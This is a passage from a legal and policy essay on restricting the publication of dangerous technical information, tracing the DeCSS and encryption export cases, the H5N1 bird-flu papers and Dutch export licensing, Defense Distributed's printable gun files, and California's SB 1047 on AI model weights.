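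Corley still lost. He compared DeCSS to a blueprint or a recipe, but the judges answered that a person must understand a recipe and decide to act on it, whereas a program can run at a click and spread worldwide just as fast. They likened DeCSS to a skeleton key. Because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it might teach a reader, they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction.

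The judges said that the ban plainly helped to prevent unauthorised access. They concluded this too quickly, because hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the time the studios sued, and some had refused to remove it. An order against one publisher could do little about that. The judges acknowledged that either some communication had to suffer or some decryption had to go unpunished, and they left that choice to Congress.

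### The padlock objection

Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, thought the reasoning in *Junger* was too broad. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he imagined the inventor of a new padlock who wants to explain how it works. The best way is to hand someone a padlock and let them take it apart. If source code is speech because it is the most precise way to convey ideas about itself, then so is the padlock. Robbing a bank would likewise be an excellent way to teach bank robbery. Because everything expresses information about itself, that test cannot distinguish speech from conduct.

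Kerr was right about the sentence in *Junger*, but his objection has less force against source code itself. Unlike a padlock, source code is written in a notation designed for readers. A mathematician can learn ideas from a page of C without running it, and some of those ideas apply to other programs. Fletcher's withdrawn opinion relied on this feature, so it answers Kerr better than the Sixth Circuit's does. The objection is stronger against object code, which most programmers would struggle to read and which people usually want so they can run it.

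Civil liberties groups and technology companies turned these cases into the slogan "code is speech", which EFF still used in 2026. Taken literally, the slogan would give every program the same protection as a newspaper article. Rozenshtein, who doubts that the reasoning extends to model weights, thinks the *Bernstein* opinion supported only the modest claim that code can be speech. A court must still ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does. In the DeCSS case, for example, the injunction against the program was upheld even though the program was speech.

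### Why the government relaxed the rules

The lawsuits usually get much of the credit for the loosening of export controls. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reported that people credited Bernstein's case and two similar ones with forcing the government to scale back the controls drastically. The dates partly support this. Clinton moved encryption export licensing to the Commerce Department seven months after Patel first held that source code was speech, and the 2000 rules appeared while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear the case. Bernstein's lawyers complained that officials kept changing the rules to derail the case.

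The 1996 change did little for researchers. The main new exceptions were for commercial goods such as mass-market software, in a trade that Patel thought might be worth billions of dollars. Pressure from industry explains this better than fear of the courts does. The government was not certain to lose in 2000, since it had persuaded the Ninth Circuit to withdraw Fletcher's opinion. Even if that opinion had survived, it would have freed only source code, and companies mostly sell object code.

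Foreign competition strengthened the industry's case. If a customer abroad can buy equally strong encryption from a foreign firm, an American ban loses the American firm a sale without making the customer's messages easier to read. The software company RSA, a computer security association and former intelligence managers argued in a brief that the controls even encouraged developers to build good encryption software outside the United States. Clinton had rejected this kind of argument in his 1996 order, asserting that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. That is possible, because a foreign product may be less convenient or less widely trusted, but the claim became harder to defend as more alternatives appeared.

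The most likely explanation is that commercial pressure loosened the controls on products, while the lawsuits led to the exception for published source code. This is an inference from the timing and from who benefited. The two pressures surely reinforced each other.

No appeals court left a binding ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. But the 2000 rules offered a practical solution by letting publishers post their source code if they notified the government.

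### What became of the feared harms

Strong encryption spread, as officials had feared, and by 2003 every web browser used it. The amount of foreign intelligence the NSA lost as a result is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the controls were worth keeping. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency was still collecting communications on an enormous scale, often by getting round encryption instead of breaking it. Police and intelligence agencies continue to complain, with reason, about messages they cannot read.

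The controls also made web software less secure. To comply, companies built deliberately weak "export" ciphers into it. In 2015, about fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring these ciphers, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

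## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2012 the Dutch government demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript about H5N1, much as American officials had done for encryption software. H5N1 is an influenza virus that kills poultry and occasionally infects people in close contact with sick birds. Doctors worldwide had recorded about 600 human cases, and about 60 per cent of those patients had died, though the real death rate may have been lower because mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus very rarely passed between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily enough to cause a pandemic.

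Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) looked for the answer. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center (Erasmus MC) in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both groups altered the virus and showed that it could then spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for humans. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

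### The request to remove the methods

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. The board advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse, but it had no legal authority over the journals (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December it recommended that they publish the findings without the details that would help someone copy the experiments. The board feared that a hostile group or government could use those details to cause a pandemic deadlier than the Spanish flu of 1918 (quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*).

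The board had never before asked for cuts to a paper. The Dutch health minister wrote in a letter to parliament that the researchers accepted them under protest (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). The US government had sought a court order against *The Progressive* but did not seek one here. It had other influence over the scientists because NIH had paid for the work. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* notes that the funding terms bound even foreign laboratories to NIH policies.

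In January 2012 about forty flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily. They planned to pause for 60 days but did not resume until January 2013.

### What publication might do

Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would help protect public health. Scientists who knew which genetic changes to look for could watch for them in birds and give early warning of a dangerous strain. Vaccine developers could use the results, and other laboratories could check them. Opponents replied that a virus might behave differently in nature than in a laboratory, and that nobody knew whether the research would lead to a working vaccine.

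The risk of misuse depended on how hard the work was to copy. Dutch MPs argued about this in a committee debate on 8 March. Van Gerven, a Socialist, quoted a virologist who said that no amateur could make the virus in an afternoon, because it took specialised equipment and laboratories. Ormel, a Christian Democrat, answered that Fouchier himself had made it sound easy in *The New York Times*. Both could have been right, since work that is easy for one of the world's best flu laboratories may be impossible almost anywhere else.

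Engel-Glatter (2014), in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, pays particular attention to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire in the lab and cannot fully write down. If this skill matters a great deal, leaving out the details would have stopped only the fairly small group of people who could follow the methods but not work them out for themselves. That group might still include a state weapons programme. The Dutch justice minister thought it unlikely that terrorists could make such a weapon with the knowledge then available, but he said this before the full methods were published.

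Gerbrands, an MP who thought the experiments should never have taken place, raised the separate risk of an accident, reminding ministers that SARS had escaped from a supposedly secure laboratory in 2004 and foot-and-mouth disease from another in 2007. Removing details from the paper could not make the virus in Rotterdam any safer. At most it would discourage other laboratories from making their own. Anyone who feared an escape more than an attack therefore had reason to object to the experiment itself. To get a permit, Erasmus MC had needed to show that it could protect its staff and keep the virus inside, but officials had not considered whether the research or its publication was desirable.

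### Vetted readers

Under the board's December plan, authorised researchers would receive the full details of the methods, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes. The idea resembles the staged release of AI models. It would have kept much of the public health benefit while withholding the methods from everyone else, but nobody found a workable way to do it.

Limiting the details to selected recipients was difficult partly because so many people needed them. The need was most urgent for health officials in countries where people were catching the virus, such as Egypt, where it had infected 163 people and killed 57. A useful list would therefore have included people in many countries, and each additional recipient would have increased the risk of a leak. Somebody also had to choose the recipients, and a country left off the list might have stopped sharing the virus samples on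 which flu research depends. The Dutch health minister told MPs that countries would withhold new viruses if they thought they gained too little from the resulting vaccine research.

Export law made it harder to share methods that a journal had deliberately left out. Export rules generally exempt published research, and Export Law Blog reported that universities often point to publication as evidence that their work qualifies. Universities could not have used that argument for the omitted methods, so a scientist might have needed a licence to send them to a colleague abroad.

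The Dutch government did once license this kind of limited sharing. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of flu experts to discuss the papers, and the licence let the researchers disclose the technology to nineteen people, identified by name and position. A Dutch official supervised, and when the meeting ended, the researchers had to take back any information they had shared. Such conditions can work for a two-day meeting but would hardly suit hundreds of laboratories over several years. The WHO experts preferred to delay the papers and eventually publish them in full. Gerbrands distrusted that advice because the panel had many virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers, and few security specialists.

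### The board changes its mind

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision, according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

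NIH's director explained, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), that the board's members had heard from more flu specialists and seen unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board had come to understand the work's value for public health. Outsiders could not check the board's reasoning because they did not have the same evidence. The lack of a system for sharing the methods with vetted readers must also have mattered, since without one the board could only recommend giving them to everybody or to almost nobody.

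*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. As with the hydrogen bomb article, that is only weak evidence that publishing was a reasonable risk.

### A manuscript as an export

Fouchier needed more than the American board's advice to publish. The Trench reports that many Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper but had no law made for the purpose, so they turned to the European Union's 2009 regulation on dual-use exports. It requires a licence to export listed goods, software or technology from the EU. The list included H5N1 and technology for modifying it.

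Henk Bleker, the junior minister in charge of export licences, told MPs that sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States was an export. For the time being, he would also treat publication in a Dutch or European journal as an export, because people far beyond Europe would read it. He had discussed this with German and British ministers, among others, and conceded that opinions differed. Ormel remarked that on this view a scientist would need a licence to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. He also asked whether Fouchier had already broken the law by presenting results in Malta. Bleker said that was possible but he could not judge.

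Officials decided on a licence by examining who would use the technology and for what. Bleker listed the considerations as security, the risk of spread to the wrong people, the scientific importance of free speech, and public health. This was an open balancing test in which freedom was one factor. The government had called scientific freedom a pillar of civilisation, and the health minister said politicians should hold off restricting it for as long as possible, but neither statement limited what officials could decide.

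Fouchier faced up to six years in prison if he published without permission. On 24 April 2012, the day after the government questioned thirty experts about the risks and benefits, he applied for a licence under protest. He received it three days later, without conditions. Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, told parliament that he had taken account of the American board's new advice and the US government's acceptance of it. The Dutch government had thus claimed the power to decide for itself and then relied on a foreign panel, a position that had already made the health minister uncomfortable in March.

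### Was it basic research?

Erasmus MC challenged the licence requirement in court even though it had the licence. It called the case a point of principle for scientific research, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, which is based on the published judgments, is the fullest English account of the litigation. The case centred on two exemptions in the EU regulation.

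The first exemption covers basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said his project met that definition because he wanted to understand the genetics of airborne transmission. But NIH had chosen his laboratory to support a US plan for pandemic flu. Arguing that the public needs a paper also makes it harder to call the research basic. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist interviewed by The Trench, noticed that Fouchier called the work fundamental in this dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

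Fouchier's side still had a reasonable point, because biologists routinely promise practical benefits when they apply for grants. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences. If a hoped-for vaccine is enough to disqualify a project, the exemption protects very little, and the word "primarily" suggests that the exemption's drafters wanted to protect more.

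The second exemption covers information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he had systematically applied techniques and knowledge already in the literature. Judge Warren had rejected a similar defence in 1979. The argument was also awkward because *Science* was interested in the paper for its new result. The exemption applies to information that people can already obtain without restriction, so the manuscript could not qualify by becoming public later.

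In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It cited the aim of stopping the spread of biological weapons and a United Nations Security Council resolution on keeping them from terrorists. That purpose makes a narrow reading of the exemptions understandable. But the regulation applied the same definitions to a machine tool and a journal article, and it did not require any assessment of how heavily a licence requirement would burden a scientist. Judge Patel had treated Bernstein's case as a constitutional question, whereas the arguments in Haarlem were mostly about what an annex to a trade regulation covered.

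Outside the courtroom, scientists argued more directly about academic freedom. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences reacted so strongly to what it saw as censorship that its leaders later regretted their tone. The European Society for Virology warned the president of the European Commission that officials might have to screen hundreds of manuscripts, delaying findings that could matter in an outbreak. The society accepted that some research carried real risks and offered to advise on them.

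### An appeal without an answer

Erasmus MC appealed, and in July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding who was right. As Charatsis explains, the judges held that an appeal must be able to improve the applicant's position. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and lost nothing except legal fees, and he could not ask for a ruling merely because it might matter in future cases. The judges concluded that the ministry should have rejected the original complaint and the district court should not have heard the case.

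The following month, the Dutch government told other countries that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. It had kept the licence requirement, but the only judgment supporting it no longer stood. Van der Bruggen thought that scientists would keep applying for licences. A researcher who wanted a ruling could go to court before applying or after a refusal. Either could delay a paper for years, and publishing without a licence risked prosecution.

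The case ended much as Bernstein's litigation did, with the courts declining to rule because the government had given the researcher what he needed. Officials can keep a legally doubtful licensing power indefinitely by granting the licences that applicants are most likely to go to court over.

Charatsis draws a more favourable lesson, that a licence requirement is not the same as a ban. Fouchier's experience supports him, since he waited only three days for his licence. But the wait was short because experts on two continents had already discussed the paper for half a year, and a less famous scientist could not count on such attention.

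In a September 2012 letter, recorded in the Tweede Kamer papers, the Dutch government admitted that it had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from grant application to publication. The Academy later recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult as their work developed. In October 2014 the government refused, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that dual-use research raises questions beyond export control, and that both offices belonged to the government.

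### From the article to the grant

American policy moved towards overseeing experiments when funders decide whether to pay for them. The advisory board had proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that successive administrations had not officially responded to it when the H5N1 papers appeared. In March 2012, while the board was reconsidering those papers, the government issued its first policy for reviewing federally funded research of this kind. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions their own duties.

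In October 2014 the US government paused funding for selected gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. It asked other funders and scientists to pause such work voluntarily. NIH ended the funding pause in December 2017, after new guidance set out how officials should review such projects individually.

A broader policy issued in 2024 combined these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The deadline passed without a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that NIH still seemed to be funding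 risky virology, to the disappointment of people who had welcomed the order.

The United States Government (2026) released the replacement on 28 July, almost eleven months late. It bars federal funding for research on a biological agent when two conditions hold:

- the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, changing the hosts it can infect, and weakening vaccines or treatments;
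- the work could have "significant negative societal consequences".

Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding, but an independent body must first review it and the scientists must plan how to avoid the forbidden result. Earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) observes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, whereas the new one depends on an estimate of what might happen. The ban is less absolute than it looks, because a footnote directs officials to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm when they decide whether research falls under it.

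Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would very probably fall under the ban today, since they increased transmissibility between mammals. Scientists in their position would be unlikely to reach the stage of having a manuscript whose publication could be disputed.

The new policy is much less strict with journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review for some papers, and nobody has to submit a manuscript to a censor. But some control over publication remains a condition of funding. A grant holder's plan may have to cover how the team will manage sensitive information, and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The definition of harmful consequences includes an "information hazard", so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people might learn from it.

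Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and a violation by one employee may count against the whole institution. The government also makes compliance a material condition of payment, so anyone who falsely certifies it can face fraud claims.

The government set an October deadline for creating the review body and a November deadline for guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. Until the agencies issue their guidance and the reviews are working, the 2025 suspension still blocks funding even for borderline research that the new policy would allow.

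### Which part of research freedom suffers

Controlling research through grants has advantages. It works before the dangerous virus exists, so it can prevent accidents as well as misuse. It also spares scientists from finishing an officially approved project and then learning they may not describe it. A court would be much less suspicious of a refused grant than of an order to withhold a paper, because the First Amendment does not normally entitle anyone to public money.

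The drawback is that officials must judge an experiment before anyone knows its result. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised when its experiment succeeded. Under the new policy, scientists who unexpectedly get a forbidden result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and they can lose their funding if they fail to recognise it. A cautious virologist will choose a different question. Flu researchers were already complaining of this before the 2026 policy. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, written after the virus had spread among cattle, argues that conservative oversight and public hostility deter scientists from studying how H5N1 might become more dangerous to people. If that is right, some of the early warning that supporters of the 2012 papers hoped for will not arrive, and nobody will be able to identify the studies that were never done.

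Poland's constitutional court has defined freedom of research as the freedom to choose a subject, choose a method and publish the results, according to *Academic Freedom as a Defensive Right*. The Dutch licence burdened only publication. American funding rules mostly restrict the choice of subject and method rather than publication, and that choice arguably matters more to a scientist. These rules are less forcible, since a researcher with private money can still legally carry on, but in practice few academic virologists could manage without federal grants. An institution that takes federal money for biology must also look for dangerous research in all its laboratories and report it every year, whoever funds it.

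The 2026 policy acknowledges that the government would need new legislation to stop all such research in the United States. It also does not restrict purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. A White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Grant conditions would have little effect on the largest AI developers because they raise their money from investors and customers. A government would need a statute or a licence requirement to control which models those companies train or release, and so would have to defend its power to impose one.

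## Computer files for printing guns

In 2013 the US government required an export licence for a set of privately made computer files. Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes public access to firearms, had been posting designs for guns and gun parts online since 2012. One set of files let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator.

The dispute that followed is the closest legal precedent for open-weight models. Most people who download a gun file want to print the gun, and few study the file for its ideas. Once others have copied the file, nobody can take it back. Model weights are harder still to read. Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer could not make sense of the raw numbers.

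### From file to gun

A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes the shape of a part. Separate software translates the shape into the printer's movements, and the user then finishes and assembles the printed pieces. The Liberator also needs a metal firing pin, and some of its parts work only after being treated with acetone.

Defense Distributed also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that carves parts out of metal. Its files contained instructions for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The lower receiver was the only part of the rifle that federal law treated as a firearm, and it ordinarily carried the serial number that police use to trace a gun (Davis, 2016, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*). People could legally make an unnumbered receiver for themselves, but doing so took tools and some machining skill. The Ghost Gunner automated most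 of this work.

All of this was legal for American citizens, and the federal government did not dispute that. It objected because foreigners could download the files too.

### The letter of May 2013

On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked Defense Distributed to take its files down while officials reviewed them. The Munitions List covered firearms and the technical data for making them, and officials again treated posting online as an export. Breaking the rules could bring a fine of more than a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison.

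Defense Distributed removed the files and asked the department which of them needed a licence. The regulations allowed 45 days for an answer, but officials took nearly two years to decide that most of the files did. By then, people had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times, and sites such as The Pirate Bay went on sharing them.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued. They argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it during the case. The trial judge refused in 2015.

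### Temporary and permanent harm

In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that refusal by two votes to one. There was no injunction against the files, although Rozenshtein describes the court as upholding one. The licence requirement was already keeping the files off Defense Distributed's website, so the government only needed the court to leave it in place.

A party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will suffer irreparable injury without the injunction, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order will not damage the public interest. Davis, writing for the majority, relied on the last two requirements and declined to consider who would probably win. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the publishers of their rights only temporarily, while files posted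 under a wrongly granted one would stay online "essentially forever".

Judge Warren had made the same comparison in the hydrogen bomb case, but he was trying to prevent a thermonuclear war. If a harm as limited as an untraceable rifle is enough, the comparison favours the government in almost any dispute about dangerous material online, because no publisher can reliably recall a file. Davis was right that a preliminary injunction would in effect have been permanent, but he could have allowed for that and still considered how likely the publishers were to win, since silencing them is worse the more likely they are to be in the right.

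Judge Jones, dissenting, thought the publishers should have won. The State Department had no interest in CAD files for jewellery or kitchen supplies, so in her view it was restricting the gun files because of their subject, and strict scrutiny applied. She thought the rules were far too broad to survive it. At the hearing, the government's lawyers would not say definitively whether officials might also regulate technical data printed in library books or *Popular Mechanics*.

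She also called the licensing system a prior restraint without the safeguards that Judge Patel had demanded in Bernstein's encryption case. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable", and the law barred courts from reviewing refusals. The government said the same data could circulate freely at American conferences and in libraries, where foreigners could read it. Justice Department lawyers had warned since the late 1970s that reviewing unclassified data before publication would probably be unconstitutional.

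The full court refused, by nine votes to five, to rehear the case, as Davis and Elrod record. In her dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, Judge Elrod accused the majority of treating "national security" as a "magic spell". She also objected to calling the harm temporary. Defense Distributed had already waited more than three years when the panel ruled.

### The government changes sides

The case settled before the trial court could decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace". It agreed to settle later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). In July the government temporarily changed the Munitions List and sent Defense Distributed a letter authorising publication.

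Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop this. In November 2019, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2019) that the change and the letter were unlawful, and cancelled them.

By then the government was preparing a permanent version. In January 2020 the State Department removed most small firearms and their files from the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department took over regulating them. Commerce's rules normally don't cover published information. But many people had objected that the move would deregulate printed guns, so the department added a clause, section 734.7(c), to keep gun files under control even after someone posts them online. The exclusion for published information is only a rule made by officials, who can narrow it for a particular kind of file, as they did here.

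Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued again, and a judge blocked the transfer of the gun files. On appeal, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), Judge Nelson held for the majority of a Ninth Circuit panel that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's new rules. Judge Whaley, dissenting, thought this let the new system escape proper oversight. The injunction ended on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

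The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. court says 'ghost gun' plans can be posted online* (2021) reported that people could now post the plans without State Department approval. That was accurate, but the Commerce Department still controlled the export of the files. The states were challenging how the government had loosened its rules, and no publisher was claiming a right, so the ruling was not about free speech.

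### New Jersey's criminal law

Export controls could not stop one American from sending a gun file to another, but New Jersey tried to do so under state law. In July 2018, as the federal settlement took effect, the state's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for public nuisance and negligence unless it stopped publishing files for New Jersey residents to use. Defense Distributed took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

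In November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun component. The ban covers distribution to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The state also made it a crime to print a gun without such a licence. Publishers do not have to submit files for approval before distributing them, though they may be prosecuted afterwards, so the objections to export licensing do not fit this law well.

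Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 with a screening system that excludes people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. Its lawyers write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that publishing files in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to millions of downloads.

Defense Distributed sued the New Jersey attorney general in Texas, and the courts disagreed for years over where the case belonged. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was wrong and had him ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused. It dismissed the case in 2023.

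### The test for code

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it does not do so automatically. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent is simply not covered", she wrote. Deciding whether particular code is covered requires "a fact-based and context-specific analysis", which considers:

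- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user would interact with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause worried that if all code counted as speech, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be suspect. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

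The court did not apply its test to gun files. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that the files had technical, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what each file contained or how people used it. Some of the material, such as a text file about federal gun law, did not fall under the New Jersey statute. The trial judge had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add the missing facts, but it declined.

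Krause's test differs from *Junger*, the encryption case from Ohio, mainly on when a court should consider what code does. The judges in *Junger* left that question until the government had to justify its rule. Under Krause's test, function can put code outside the First Amendment altogether, in which case the government has no speech claim to answer. A ban on ransomware would easily pass intermediate scrutiny, so her ransomware example does not show that the *Junger* approach is unworkable. However, that approach would require governments to defend a great many ordinary software rules on free speech grounds.

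Under the new test, a court could treat gun files as speech or as tools. Blackman and Flores argue that the files resemble blueprints and "do not self-execute". Judge Jones made a similar point in 2016, writing that CAD files differ from blueprints only in degree. Object code also needs a computer to run, so the need for a machine cannot decide whether a file is speech. But printing and finishing a gun takes more work than the single click that counted against Corley's program for unlocking DVDs. A designer can also open a CAD file to study or change the shape, though a customer can print it without understanding it. The test depends heavily on use, so the same file might be speech when one designer sends it to another and a tool when a customer downloads it. Someone who posts the file publicly cannot know how a court will classify it.

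Each side exaggerated the result. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blamed the dismissal largely on legal technicalities, although the court had adopted a rule that makes such cases harder to bring. Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida applied the same five considerations in another case and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from Everytown Law, a gun-control organisation that had supported New Jersey in court, claimed too much, because the judges did not decide whether the state may ban files that do count as speech.

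Defense Distributed asked the US Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

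More than thirteen years after the State Department's letter, no appeals court has decided whether a printable gun file is speech, whether posting one is an export, or whether the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. Individual judges have given views on the free speech claim without settling it. In 2015 the Texas trial judge thought the publishers had not shown that they would probably win, but he had already refused the injunction on other grounds. Judge Jones, dissenting, thought the restriction was unconstitutional. The Third Circuit did reject the argument that New Jersey's law was too vague, and it dismissed a claim based on the right to bear arms because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the law had stopped anyone from printing a gun. The lack of a resolution favours New Jersey, because its law remains in force and Defense Distributed obeys it.

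### Is restriction pointless once copies exist?

Defense Distributed told the Fifth Circuit that it was absurd to stop it from posting files that anyone could get from The Pirate Bay. If the files were that easy to get, the restriction hardly lowers the probability of harm, and even a small burden on speech outweighs the benefit. The restriction also burdens the wrong people, because Defense Distributed took its files down when officials told it to and now screens its customers, whereas a pirate site has no reason to do either. Other designers kept working, and by late 2015 plans for a printable revolver were online.

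Davis answered that Defense Distributed intended to release new files, which the pirate sites did not yet have, so most of the potential harm was still preventable. Davis also argued that while the world might be full of small arms, few people could yet make an untraceable one without technical skill. Everytown Law adds that someone who downloads a gun file faces no background check or age check. Some people who could not pass those checks will give up if they cannot easily find a file that works. Years after the first files had spread online, Everytown warned in *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D-Printed Firearms Files* (2021) that open publication would "enable widespread illegal firearms possession".

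The reply is right in principle, because a restriction can prevent some harm without stopping everyone. How much it prevents depends on how hard the other steps in making the gun are. Anyone who can print, treat and assemble a Liberator can probably also find a copy of the file, so hiding it makes the gun only slightly harder to make. Hiding the files matters more for the Ghost Gunner, a machine that removes most of the other work. The State Department apparently agreed, since it restricted the milling files but not the export of the machine or its manual.

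Restricting a file makes most sense when nobody has released it, and only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. The argument that restricting old files is futile also weakens the case for publishing them. If copies are everywhere, a New Jersey resident who wants to study the Liberator loses little when Defense Distributed turns him away. The heaviest remaining burden is on the publisher, who risks prison for sending people something they could find elsewhere.

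Neither side has had to prove its estimate in court. If the Supreme Court revived the case and a judge then applied intermediate scrutiny, New Jersey would have to show that its law materially reduces the number of untraceable guns, even though the files are already circulating.

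## California's SB 1047 and whether model weights are speech

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made it illegal to release some AI models. The bill never became law, but it led American lawyers to argue in detail about whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights, a question no court had ruled on.

### What the bill covered

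SB 1047 would have applied only to very large models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Few universities or small firms could have spent enough to fall under the bill.

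The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
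- other harms of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that only repeated a chemistry textbook would not have counted as dangerous. With this exclusion, the legislature wrote a version of marginal risk into the bill.

### Why open release was difficult

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that the version of SB 1047 the state Senate passed in May 2024 gave developers two ways to comply. A developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. If it could not, it had to take precautions to stop users from exploiting those capabilities.

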